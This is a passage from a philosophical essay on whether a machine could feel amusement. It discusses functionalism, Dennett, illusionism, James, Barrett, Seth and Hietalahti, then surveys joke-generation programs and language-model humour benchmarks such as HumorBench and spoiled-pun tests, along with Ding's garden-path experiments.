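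Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, raises a different problem, about what counts as performing a computation. Developing an argument Putnam published in 1988, he contends that if running a program were enough for feeling, feelings would be everywhere. A stone passes through a long series of physical states as it warms in the sun. If somebody labelled one of these states "accepts *box*" and a later one "deletes *box*", the stone would, under those labels, have gone through the steps of getting the joke about Uncle William.

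A functionalist can answer with Chalmers's definition of organisation, which requires the parts of a system to depend on one another and on the input in the specified way. If the second speaker had said "lid" instead of "leg", the computer would have kept "box", while the stone would have warmed up just as before. So the third premise is defensible only if "performs the computation" includes what the system would have done with other inputs. By that standard, a machine that replayed a recording of another machine's states would not be performing the computation.

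### Dennett on pain, and whether amusement is like it

Dennett's main conclusion was that nobody can build a computer that feels pain, because the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent, so no theory, and therefore no robot, could satisfy everything we demand of pain.

He reached this view by trying to design the robot. He drew a flow chart of what happens to a pain signal in a human, using the neuroscience of the time. One route runs through evolutionarily older parts of the brain and makes the signal unpleasant. Another runs to the cortex, which identifies where the pain is and what it is like. Other boxes stand for beliefs, desires and actions. The chart covered the causes and effects of pain in some detail, but it had no box for the pain itself. Adding one between the causes and the effects wouldn't help, because the designer would have nothing left to put in it.

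Drugs can separate feeling pain from minding it or showing it. Patients who receive morphine after a pain has begun often say that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. In the 1940s some doctors operated on patients, many of them small children, under curare, which they believed was an anaesthetic but which only paralyses. The patients felt the surgery but couldn't move, and the doctors didn't believe their complaints until a colleague took the drug himself as a test.

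Most people think that anyone who believes they are in pain is in pain, and that pain is awful by its nature. The morphine patients appear to believe that they are in pain, yet nothing awful is happening to them, so one of the two ideas must be given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes two threads in the common-sense conception of pain that "pull in opposite directions". Dennett recommended giving up every supposedly essential feature of pain and letting brain scientists discover which states normally produce its normal effects. An engineer could then in principle build a robot with those states. He added that thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot even if the public was slow to accept that it really suffered.

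Is the concept of amusement incoherent in the same way? People tend to assume that they know when they are amused and that amusement is pleasant. To challenge these assumptions, we would need someone who sincerely claims to be amused but takes no pleasure in it. The patients with frontal damage, who could tell which cartoons were humorous but whose emotional responses were disturbed, come close. But they pose no paradox, because they can say that a cartoon is funny but doesn't amuse them, as people often say of jokes they have heard too often. Ordinary language allows this because "funny" describes the joke and "amused" describes the person, whereas we have no comparable pair of words for pain.

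People also claim less authority over their own amusement than over their own pain. If a man says that a rude joke didn't amuse him while he is biting his lip and shaking, his friends won't believe him. We therefore lose little by accepting that people can be wrong about whether they are amused.

The concept of amusement is imprecise. Michael Clark made enjoyment part of amusement, Suslov thought it inessential, and ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle the matter. It is also unclear whether Itzhak Fried's patient was amused when she laughed at a picture of a horse while a current was applied to her brain. Still, an imprecise concept is easier to work with than a contradictory one, because an engineer can state which version a machine is meant to satisfy. Dennett could excuse a robot for failing to feel pain as we ordinarily conceive it, since nothing could meet inconsistent demands. If the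 demands on amusement are consistent, we can't excuse a machine that fails to meet them on those grounds.

### The illusionist's answer

Later, in *Quining Qualia*, Dennett turned to felt qualities in general. He wanted to make people less comfortable assuming they know what "qualia" means, and compared the idea to *élan vital*, the life force some once used to explain living things. The philosopher Keith Frankish has since popularised the name *illusionism* for the view that felt qualities, as philosophers usually describe them, don't exist. On this view, people really are amused and their amusement affects them, but the private, indescribable quality that seems to come with it is a kind of mistake the brain makes about its own states.

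The obvious objection to illusionism is that an illusion of feeling would itself be a feeling. If a joke seems to give me a warm glow, surely I have the glow. Illusionists answer that "seems" here means only that the brain represents itself as having a glow, and that this representation can be false. Many people find this impossible to believe, which illusionists expect, because a strong illusion persists even after it has been explained.

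The example of the woman in the comedy club is a reason to take the view seriously. Her organisation fully explains why she judges and says that the show is giving her pleasure, whether or not there is any glow. The same kind of explanation presumably applies to everyone else. If so, we would be certain that we have something beyond the role even if we didn't, so our certainty is poor evidence that we do.

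An illusionist can accept the functionalist's first premise without worrying about Jefferson or Block, because illusionists deny that there is any further quality for the role to leave out. The computer scientist Drew McDermott similarly argues that any intelligent robot would have to exhibit something very like consciousness, and that this is exactly what we mean by human consciousness, even if that seems counterintuitive. But even if illusionism is right, a machine might also need to monitor its own states and represent them to itself as having a special, indescribable quality to be amused in quite the way we are. That is an engineering task, though nobody knows how to do it.

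### What this means for Suslov's model

Suslov began his 1994 paper by remarking that people often treat the idea that a computer can "feel" as sacrilege. He then proposed giving computers a sense of humour, which he described as the ability to react to jokes. Reacting to jokes is much less than feeling, and the rest of the paper is about the reaction. His account of the other emotions, as reports on how the processing is going, doesn't show that a computer would feel them either. He writes that the person "perceives such information as emotions", but the model specifies only the information, not the perceiving.

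If feeling is beyond computation, the model could still be right about people. It could explain which events in the brain give rise to amusement, why timing matters and why puns go stale. A program that ran the model would be useful for prediction, as a hurricane simulation is. Given a joke and a listener's working memory, it might predict whether the listener will laugh, and psychologists could check the prediction. The program would also have a sense of humour in Suslov's thin sense, as would any program that reacted to the right jokes, but it would not feel amused.

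Even if computation can produce feeling, Suslov's computer wouldn't necessarily be amused. A functionalist attributes amusement only to a machine with a state that plays the whole role of amusement, and the forced deletion plays little of that role. It gives the machine no pleasure, even in the functionalist's sense of a state that makes it seek more of the same, and it doesn't affect what the machine does next. Captioning software already deletes readings in this way, and a functionalist has a clear reason to say that it isn't amused. The replacement argument doesn't show that Suslov's computer would be amused either, since it covers only systems organised like a brain.

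Suslov's comparison of laughing with sneezing works if a sense of humour is only a way of getting information into consciousness quickly, since a sneeze clears the airways whether or not the person enjoys it. But a pump could also clear the airways without sneezing, so performing the same function isn't enough to make something a sneeze.

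## Whether amusement needs a body, something at stake, or a self

Even if computation can produce feeling, an ordinary computer may lack something else that amusement requires. It has no body to laugh with, it loses nothing when it makes a mistake, and it may have no idea of itself. Most arguments that these things matter are about emotion or consciousness in general, and they apply less clearly to amusement than to fear.

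### The body

William James argued in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. On his account, seeing a bear directly causes bodily changes, and our feeling of those changes is the fear. This reverses the common-sense order, so that we are afraid because we tremble and sorry because we cry. The Danish physician Carl Lange soon published a similar view, so psychologists call it the James–Lange theory. Applied to a joke, it implies that the punchline causes the smile and the shaking chest, and that amusement is the feeling of them, whereas people usually suppose that they laugh because they find something funny.

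James's main argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong emotion and then take away every feeling of its bodily symptoms. He thought that only "a cold and neutral state of intellectual perception" would remain. He suggested trying this with something ludicrous, by imagining away all laughter and any tendency to laugh. Many people protested that they always had to laugh at a funny object, but James was asking what the feeling would be like without the laughter. His own answer was that only the perception that the object belongs to the class "funny" would remain, and a joke detector can already make that classification.

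If James is right, Suslov was wrong to treat laughter as an overflow that amusement can occur without. The amusement would be the feeling of that overflow. A computer that ran Suslov's model would not be amused, even if it played a recorded laugh, because it would have no sensation of laughing.

The best reply starts from an exception that James made himself. He limited his theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression and set aside others, such as the "real intellectual delight" of solving a problem. If Suls was right that getting a joke is a kind of problem-solving, quiet amusement might belong with these exceptions. But James took back much of what he had allowed at the end of his article. He wrote that unless we actually laugh at a neat device or thrill at a just act, our state is more like a judgement than an emotion, as with the expert critic whose highest praise is "not so very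 bad".

A comedy writer who hears a good joke and says "that's funny" without smiling may, like a critic, be judging the joke without being amused. But someone quietly reading a comic novel can be enjoying it. James would say that the reader's body is doing more than the reader notices. He may be right, but people nearly always have some bodily sensation, so having one while enjoying a novel doesn't show that the pleasure consists of that sensation.

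James also inferred from his theory that deliberately producing the signs of an emotion should produce the emotion. If so, laughing for any reason should be at least a little amusing. Yet several of Bican Demir and colleagues' patients laughed during seizures and felt no mirth. James could answer that a seizure reproduces only some of the bodily changes. He thought we can imitate what the voluntary muscles do but not what the heart, skin and glands do, so an imitated emotion feels hollow, like an imitated sneeze. This is a fair defence, but he never said which of these other changes turn laughter into amusement.

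A German doctor named Strümpell had a patient whose case tested James's theory. The boy, a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice, had no sensation anywhere, inside or out, except in one eye and one ear. He still seemed ashamed when he soiled his bed, and sad that he could no longer taste a favourite dish. He quarrelled with the attendants and feared punishment. When James wrote to ask about him, Strümpell replied that the case did not exactly favour the theory. James pointed out that Strümpell had seen only the outward signs, and that nobody had asked the boy what he felt. But he admitted that the theory would fall if such a patient recognised the same feelings he'd had before losing sensation.

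James's theory of emotion may not be true of machines, even if it is true of people. He said that emotion without bodily feeling was inconceivable "for us", and he declined to say that pure spirits must lead cold intellectual lives.

### Barrett's constructed emotions

In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory, emotion depends on both the body and concepts. According to *The theory of constructed emotion* (Barrett, 2017), the brain has no separate circuit for each emotion. It constantly predicts what the body will need, adjusts the body in advance, and represents the body's condition as it does so. *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* calls this representation "core affect". It can be pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or agitated, but it isn't yet anger or joy. The brain turns it into a particular emotion by using concepts to make sense of it. *Putting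 Emotional Memories in Context* explains that people learn these concepts from their own past and from one another.

On this theory, a pleasant jolt and a catch in the breath become amusement when the brain interprets them, in that situation, as finding something funny. This explains the patients' laughter better than James's theory does. A person who starts laughing during a seizure has some of the right bodily changes, but nothing around them fits the concept of amusement. Itzhak Fried's patient attributed her merriment to a picture of a horse, as we would expect if her brain was trying to explain the state of her body. But the theory doesn't predict which patients will find an explanation for their laughter and which won't.

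*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that Barrett's emphasis on signals from inside the body is hard to reconcile with the evidence about the James–Lange theory. It defends Rolls's rival theory that emotions are states produced by rewards and punishments, and that these states give an animal its goals for action. If Rolls is right, the machine that Hurley and colleagues describe, which receives a reward for catching its own mistakes, would not also need signals from inside a body to be amused.

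If amusement does need bodily signals, an engineer could supply them. James described emotion as a circuit in which the brain perceives an object, reflexes change the muscles and organs, and the brain perceives those changes along with the object. The robot ERICA can already laugh. Its designers could add a bellows for breath, and sensors that report the bellows' movements to the program that chooses what ERICA does next. Barrett calls her theory a "brain-based, computational account", which suggests that a machine could at least run the part that applies concepts to signals.

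A simpler design would drop the bellows and store a simulated pulse and breathing rate instead. Seth (2025) notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should do as well as a robotic one. James also gives this design some support, because he thought the mere idea of bodily symptoms could sometimes produce an emotion. Someone who has fainted at the sight of blood may feel dread while surgeons prepare to operate, before anyone has bled.

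But a number labelled "pulse" that rises at every punchline and affects nothing else is just another label. A person's pulse matters because the heart has to supply the muscles, and breathlessness matters because people need air. For the machine's signals to matter in a similar way, they would have to track something the machine has to regulate.

### Machines that could come to harm

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio want to build machines that must regulate their own internal condition. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. Living things have one underlying goal of their own, to stay alive. They pursue it through homeostasis, the regulation of the body to keep its internal conditions compatible with life. Man and Damasio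 hold that in creatures with minds, feelings express how that regulation is going.

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, but it has no condition of its own to protect. Man and Damasio propose robots that would have to maintain themselves. They suggest soft materials and draw on work that includes electronic skin that detects damage in several places and circuits that repair themselves. Such a robot could register a small cut as a small setback and change its behaviour before anything worse happened. Man and Damasio expect "equivalents to feeling", and say only that a machine with something like homeostasis might acquire a source of motivation.

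The neuroscientist Anil Seth sets a stricter requirement. He defends *biological naturalism*, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His argument starts with how emotion differs from sight. When people look at a cup, their brains mainly work out what is there. When the brain makes predictions about the inside of the body, those predictions mainly help keep the body within safe limits. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experience is mostly just of objects.

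Seth then argues that this regulation extends to individual cells, which have to keep themselves alive. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Cells also continually remake their own parts, unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than itself. If a neuron's signals depend on keeping itself alive, engineers may be unable to copy the signals in silicon without also copying the processes that keep the neuron alive. Seth therefore doubts that anyone could carry out Chalmers's neuron-by-neuron replacement.

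The soft robot probably doesn't meet this standard. Seth accepts that a robot with a body to power and maintain could have a real, non-biological homeostasis, but the robot would not produce itself. He doesn't insist that consciousness requires carbon, and allows that a machine might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense. He also says that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

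### The replies to Seth

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the consciousness researcher Johannes Kleiner doubts that the properties Seth mentions belong only to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI and build robots with bodies, and if self-maintenance was useful in evolution, they may find it useful too. The biological naturalist must then either count some of these machines as alive or keep appealing to whichever property of life nobody has copied yet. Seth seems willing to count some of them as alive, but then the claim that only living things are conscious rules out much less than it first appears to.

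In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks what biology is supposed to contribute to consciousness. One possibility is that computers will never match some broad ability that consciousness requires. Anyone who believes this has to say what the ability is and why computers can't have it, even though frogs may be conscious and don't do anything very sophisticated. The other possibility is that a computer could match a frog in every broad respect and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel can't rule this out, but he thinks it needs an argument, because it would mean that consciousness plays no important psychological role. He adds that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved with very different chemistry, and it would be odd if we were conscious and they were not. If conscious beings can differ somewhat in what they are made of,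 anyone who rules out computers has to explain why silicon is too different.

A machine might stop what it was doing when it heard a joke, seek out more jokes and repeat them to other machines, and a biological naturalist could still say that it felt nothing. This is the main worry about machine amusement, but it is a doubt about feeling in general and doesn't identify anything that amusement in particular needs and the machine lacks.

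In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts biological naturalism but argues against the theory of the brain on which Seth bases it. In its most ambitious form, that theory says that everything an organism does serves to make its sensory input less surprising. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is the male funnel-web spider, which spends nearly all its life in a den ambushing prey. Staying there would always be less surprising than going out, but no female will come to him, so a male that always avoided surprise would never reproduce. Godfrey-Smith also cites corals, which release eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they timed it well, so better timing can't make their later sensations more predictable.

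Comedy is also a problem for the ambitious theory, because people pay a comedian to break their expectations when they could stay at home with jokes they already know. Seth has answered similar objections by saying that a complex system must let some things change so that others can stay the same. A defender might add that jokes give people harmless practice at correcting their predictions, which is close to what Hurley and colleagues say. That is plausible for jokes, but it doesn't explain the spider's behaviour, since he would be more likely to survive if he stayed in.

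### What could be at stake in a joke

Amusement looks like a counterexample to the idea that emotions depend on having something to lose. Nobody's survival depends on a joke about goldfish in a tank, and a listener with something at stake would probably be less amused. If feelings reflect how well the body is regulating itself, it is also hard to see what amusement at a pun would reflect. A long fit of laughter even makes that regulation worse for a while, since it leaves people gasping.

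Even if a listener needs no stake in a particular joke, amusement may still require a listener to whom some things matter. The diner with the ketchup stain could tell a harmless spill from a harmful one. A program with no concerns has no such basis for telling them apart. It might treat every incongruity as harmless, in which case it would be amused even by burnt houses. A programmer could instead give it a list of what harms people. The list might help it predict what amuses them, but it would describe their concerns rather than any of the program's own.

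A soft robot could discover for itself that an apparent danger was harmless. Suppose it is emptying a box when its skin detects a sharp edge, and it pulls back. Its camera then shows that the edge belongs to a rubber knife. The robot had accepted that it was in danger, and now it finds that it was wrong and that no harm was done. If it received a reward for this discovery, it would have a much better claim to amusement than a captioning program does. It might only be relieved, though. A relieved robot could go back to emptying the box, whereas an amused one might poke the knife again or show it to another robot.

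The robot would also need to be able to stop looking after itself for a moment. If it spent all its spare time protecting itself, it would have plenty at stake but no time for jokes. Hietalahti quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that in playful words and deeds "nothing is sought beyond the soul's pleasure", and thought people need them as a rest from serious work.

The robot in the rubber knife example need not be concerned with survival. Its concern could be finishing a task or keeping its beliefs accurate, and a harmless mistake about either would fit the same pattern. People also joke when survival is no longer possible, as Thomas More is supposed to have done on the scaffold. Seth could fairly reply that More's body was still regulating itself while he joked. Even so, there is good reason to think that an amused machine must have concerns, but much weaker reason to think that it must be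 able to die.

### Hietalahti's five conditions

A machine might have concerns without conceiving of itself as the one who has them. Hietalahti thinks a humanlike sense of humour requires such a self-conception, because he sees humour as part of a whole personality rather than a separate skill. He lists five conditions a machine would have to meet, and says even these may not be enough.

He is asking about a developed sense of humour, so his conditions may be too demanding for simple amusement. Babies laugh at peekaboo before they can do most of what he lists. The table compares a baby with an adult who laughs on finding a pair of glasses on their own head.

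| Condition | Hietalahti's explanation | Baby at peekaboo | Adult with the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview | Understanding contexts | A few expectations about faces | Yes |
| Self-consciousness | Being aware of oneself | Probably only of its body | Yes |
| Self-reflection | Being able to evaluate oneself | No | Yes |
| Self-criticism | Being able to criticise oneself | No | Yes, mildly |
| Losing control | Being able to go against one's programming | Can't help laughing | Perhaps, for a moment |

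Some kind of worldview does seem necessary. Hietalahti argues that humour depends on knowing a good deal but not everything. A being that knew everything could never be surprised, and an animal without our cultural categories couldn't notice when two of them clash. Every real program has gaps in its knowledge, so omniscience wouldn't stop a computer from being surprised. How much a machine needs to know depends on the joke. The goldfish joke requires some knowledge of aquariums and armies, while peekaboo requires little more than the expectation that a face will stay where it is.

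Hietalahti illustrates the difficulty with Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who can define a joke and copy a comedian's routine exactly but doesn't amuse the crew. Data lacks a sense of what suits the occasion. This is a serious handicap for a comedian, but it would not prevent him from being amused by something simpler, since babies also lack that sense and can still be amused.

A developed sense of humour includes self-reflection and self-criticism. Hietalahti considers laughing at oneself its highest form, because people who do it recognise their own limits and may try to become better. An adult reading a pun about a cow has these abilities but doesn't seem to use them. The baby's case matters because we can't be sure from the adult alone that these abilities contribute nothing.

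The check isn't perfect, because the baby may not be amused at all. On Barrett's theory, a baby who hasn't learned any concept of funniness would presumably feel pleasure and excitement, but not amusement. A language model is in almost the opposite position, since it can use the word "funny" correctly in thousands of situations but has no pulse or breath to apply it to.

A baby that doesn't recognise itself in a mirror still has some kind of self. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) describes a more basic kind of self, the experience of being a body, which comes before self-reflection. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, connect this embodied self with how the brain regulates the body's internal state. If they are right, the baby has the kind of self that a computer most obviously lacks. Babies' enjoyment of peekaboo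 therefore shows that simple amusement may not need self-criticism, but it can't show that amusement needs no self.

Hietalahti takes the strangest item on the list, losing control, from the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who held that in laughter the body overpowers us and we are no longer masters of ourselves. Hietalahti turns this into a requirement that the machine be "able to go against its programming". But someone who gets the giggles at a funeral is going against their intentions, not against the workings of their nervous system. The equivalent in a machine would be a process that interrupts its current plan and that its planning system can't simply switch off. A programmer could deliberately write such a process, and it would have a purpose on Minsky's account of laughter, in which the shaking breaks off an absurd line of thought. Such a process would make the machine's amusement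 more like a fit of laughter, but the reader with the comic novel shows that people can be amused without losing control.

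## What computer programs can do with jokes

Computer programs can do a good deal with jokes, though they have no bodies to laugh with and nothing at stake. In 1994 a program could make a passable riddle, and by 2025 the best language models could explain most of the captions in a set of magazine cartoons. Whether a program could be amused depends more on how it processes jokes than on how well it does so. Suslov's model, for instance, applies only if the joke first misleads the program.

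### From riddles to ChatGPT

Binsted and Ritchie's *An implemented model of punning riddles* describes JAPE, a program that makes riddles from a dictionary that contains no information about what is funny. A *schema* specifies how the key words must be related, and a *template* turns them into a question and an answer. One of JAPE's riddles asks for the difference between leaves and a car, and the answer is that you brush and rake one but rush and brake the other.

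The researchers later tested JAPE's riddles on 120 children aged eight to eleven. According to *Computational research and the case for taking humor seriously* (Cowie, 2023), the children found the best ones about as amusing as the riddles in children's books. Many of the others made no sense. JAPE matched words by rule and never formed an expectation for a punchline to break.

In *Can Computers Create Humor?*, Ritchie (2009) thought the lack of a precise theory of humour was holding the field back. Philosophers had offered many ideas, but nobody had defined incongruity or its resolution exactly enough for a programmer to use. Programmers therefore picked one narrow kind of joke, found a pattern in the examples and wrote rules to reproduce it. Ritchie also thought that a program could explain humour only if it built jokes out of parts that weren't humorous. If one part was a "black box" that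 produced the humour, the programmer would still have to explain how that part worked.

Large language models avoid the need for a theory of humour by learning from huge quantities of text, including jokes. They are almost entirely black boxes by Ritchie's standard, so we learn less about humour from their success than we did from JAPE's modest riddles.

*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023) found that ChatGPT could explain puns that followed a pattern it had learned but failed with other kinds. *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (Borodach, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in the same study, just 25 jokes made up 90 per cent of those the model produced, and that when asked to explain an ordinary sentence, it treated the sentence as a joke and invented an explanation. Models have since become much better at explaining real jokes, but in 2025 they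 still often mistook ordinary text for jokes.

### Explaining, spotting and sorting jokes

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents HumorBench, a test that uses about 300 cartoons, many from the *New Yorker* caption contest. A model receives a description of the cartoon and its caption, and has to explain the joke. In one cartoon, a man in a suit addresses some woodland animals from a podium and says, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word also means the animal. The researchers listed 499 such elements and had GPT-4o check whether each explanation contained them. Its verdicts matched human experts' 92 per cent of the time, though it was somewhat lenient.

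In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested whether language models recognise when a pun no longer works. They spoiled each of 200 puns in four ways. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "drag on", and they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". They then asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, whether each sentence contained a pun.

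Borodach and colleagues instead had models sort 1,392 texts into five types of joke and a class of ordinary sentences. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a class and rarely puts other texts in it.

| Task | Results |
|---|---|
| Explain a cartoon caption (all 499 elements) | o3 87.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.4%, DeepSeek-R1 79.8% |
| The same, on the 100 elements that models missed most often | o3 59.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.4% |
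| Recognise that a spoiled pun is not a pun | GPT-4o, the best model, 33% to 59% depending on the change |
| Sort texts into six classes | RoBERTa 0.86, GPT-4o with extra training 0.85, GPT-4 without examples 0.50 |

The researchers give no human scores for these tasks. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey of tests that mostly use pictures, does include some, and people scored higher than GPT-4o on several of the tests. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the kinds of mistake they made are more informative than their exact scores.

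Models could explain subtle cartoons but not tell that a pun was broken, probably because every item in HumorBench is a real joke, so a model can safely assume there is one. That assumption fails on the spoiled puns. GPT-4o did worst with replacements that sounded like the original, such as "brag gone", and accepted about two thirds of them as puns. Some people might too, since "drag on" is still faintly audible in it, and Zangari and Marcuzzo admit that some of their sentences may be accidental puns. But models also often accepted replacements in which nobody should hear a pun, such as fairy tales that tend to tick.

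Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models silently repaired the puns. Five native English speakers reviewed 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the model had proposed a meaning that nothing in the sentence supported. GPT-4o could find a second meaning but repeatedly failed to tell whether the sentence supported it. Kao and colleagues measured this support for each meaning as distinctiveness.

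The models also tended to label any sentence that followed a common pun pattern, such as that of "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", as a pun. About 98 per cent of the ordinary test sentences that GPT-4o labelled as puns were puns. The figure fell to 80 per cent on a set in which half the sentences used such a pattern without a pun.

Sorting jokes is weaker evidence of understanding. Borodach and colleagues took all their dark jokes from one website and their irony jokes from two others, so a model could partly have learned the style of each site. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained RoBERTa, the small 2019 model that did best, on a standard collection of puns. It scored an F1 of 0.93 on other puns from that collection, but only 0.64 on newly gathered ones.

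Models do not seem to share people's taste either. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models played 9,894 rounds of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players pick the funniest card. Their choices matched people's only modestly and matched one another's much better, partly because they favoured cards in certain positions. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used Oogiri, a Japanese game of giving funny answers to a prompt. Models gave high scores to irrelevant answers that people rated as not funny at all. But people's judgements are an unreliable standard, since three people who compared pairs of jokes for *HumorGen* (2026) agreed on only about a third of the pairs.

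DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its V3 model, to reason by giving it only problems in subjects such as mathematics and science. On the hardest cartoon elements in HumorBench, R1-Zero scored 51 per cent and V3 scored 40 per cent. The extra training contained no jokes, so it must have improved some more general skill. This fits Suls's view that getting a joke is a kind of problem-solving, and a model could get this result without enjoying the solution.

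### Programs built on incongruity

Some programmers have tried to build the incongruity theory into their programs. In 2007 Hans Wim Tinholt and Anton Nijholt used Raskin's idea of opposed scripts to make jokes out of ambiguous pronouns. Given the sentence "The cops arrested the demonstrators because they were violent," their program could generate a question about whether the cops were violent. It looked for two possible meanings of "they" that had most properties in common but differed sharply in at least one. The program does use incongruity, though only in a narrow way, and Ritchie reports that it made too many errors to use in a chat program.

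In *THInC*, De Marez, Winters and Rigouts Terryn (2024) covered more kinds of humour by building separate classifiers for the superiority, relief, incongruity and incongruity-resolution theories. Together the four classifiers used 155 measurements of a text and reached an F1 of 0.85 at telling jokes from other texts. An ordinary RoBERTa model, with no theory built in, reached 0.94.

The measurements are only loosely connected to the theories. For example, the program feeds a joke to an emotion detector a little at a time, records how angry the text seems at each point, and treats a sudden jump in anger as a sign of incongruity. In a joke about a vampire hunter who invites vampires to dinner and serves garlic bread, the anger score jumps by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. A jump in anger isn't a clash between two readings, though it may well help to identify jokes. De Marez and colleagues say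 that their program cannot yet fully represent two scenarios at once, which most incongruity theories require.

The relief classifier scored 0.82 and the incongruity classifier 0.80, but the higher score isn't evidence for the relief theory. De Marez and colleagues had predicted that jokes would become more optimistic as they went on, and what the classifier learned about optimism didn't match this.

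A language model offers a more direct measure of broken expectations, because it gives a probability for every possible next word. Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, had the model GPT-2 read the first sentence of a joke and then calculated how improbable it found the second. For a punchline of *n* words or word fragments, the measure is:

Surprisal = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log P(wordᵢ | everything before it)

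They also measured how uncertain GPT-2 was about each next word. They used 3,052 texts, half of them jokes, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Surprisal alone identified jokes with 55.7 per cent accuracy, uncertainty alone with 57.4 per cent, and the two together with 58.3 per cent.

Averaging may be part of the problem. Suppose that a ten-word punchline has nine words with a probability of 0.5 each and one twist word with a probability of 0.001. Its average surprisal is 1.31. A dull sentence in which every word has a probability of 0.25 scores 1.39, so the measure ranks it above the joke.

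Surprise doesn't reliably fall at the end of a joke either. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) cites research in which replacing improbable words with predictable ones could remove the humour. But in its own sample of ordinary jokes, the most surprising words came more often in the first half, with only a small peak at the end. A measure by He and colleagues worked better for puns, but even that can't show that one reading has replaced another. To test for that, researchers have to look at what happens inside a model as it processes a joke.

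### Whether a language model meets Suslov's conditions

According to Suslov, a listener's brain accepts one reading of a joke, keeps a rival in memory, and must delete the accepted reading when the rival overtakes it. A set-up could also mislead a language model that receives the whole joke at once, because most current models process text from left to right. For each word, the model computes an internal state from that word and the ones before it. It can use this state when processing later words, but those words can't change it, so the model processes the set-up before the punchline can influence it.

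Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested 24 openly available language models on *garden-path sentences*, which lead the reader into a mistake about grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, and have to start again when they reach "ran." The models had up to 70 billion parameters each.

The models did form the wrong reading. In seven of them, a simple classifier could detect from the internal states, with at least 96 per cent accuracy, whether a model had taken a noun as the object of the verb or as the subject of a new clause. The models may also keep a rival reading. Ding cites work by Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller, who found signs of both readings in small models partway through such sentences. But leaning towards a reading does not amount to accepting it in Suslov's sense, because a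 language model has no deadline and produces no output until it has processed the whole text.

The models clearly differ from Suslov's description in how they handle deletion of the wrong reading. After the sentence about the deer, Ding gave them the beginning of another, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". This made the models more likely to treat the baby as what the nurse washed. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the man actually hunted the deer. The wrong reading was still influencing the models after the sentence had ruled it out.

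Ding then replaced the internal states for "the deer" with the ones a model computes when a comma after "hunted" prevents the mistake. This almost eliminated the effect in the two largest models in this experiment, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left it largely intact. The models had computed a corrected reading, but they also retained the old one and used it in processing later text.

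People don't delete misreadings completely either. In a 2006 experiment that Ding describes, people who had read a garden-path sentence completed a new fragment with an object 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 29.1 per cent when a comma had prevented the mistake. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, found that both people and models struggle with questions about such sentences. Suslov could reasonably reply that the brain deletes a reading from consciousness but not from every part of memory. A joke probably needs the old reading to survive somewhere so that the listener can find the new one incongruous with it. But the models Ding tested have no separate place from which the old reading disappears.

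Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which brings them closer to Suslov's conditions. Such a model can write that Uncle William's chest is a box, read on, and then write that this was wrong. But the rejected words usually stay in the text it is working from. Ding also told models that a meeting was on Thursday and then corrected this to Monday. In eight of nine models, "Thursday" still influenced later predictions.

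Ding found one effect that Suslov's machine lacks. After a garden-path sentence, many of the models showed less surprise at the next one, and the change was greater when the first correction had been more surprising. This is closer to what Hurley and colleagues describe, but Ding's experiments don't show the reward that their theory requires.

RoBERTa is even further from Suslov's model, because it processes all the words together rather than from left to right. The punchline can therefore affect its interpretation of the set-up from the start. It still sorted jokes as well as GPT-4o did, so a program can do well on at least some joke tests without being misled first.

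### Joke scores as evidence of amusement

Shammi and Stuss's study of patients with frontal damage suggests that a high score on these tests is poor evidence of amusement. HumorBench, by design, does not measure whether a joke is enjoyable. A model's description of a joke as hilarious provides little further evidence, since the model has learned from text in which people say such things about jokes.

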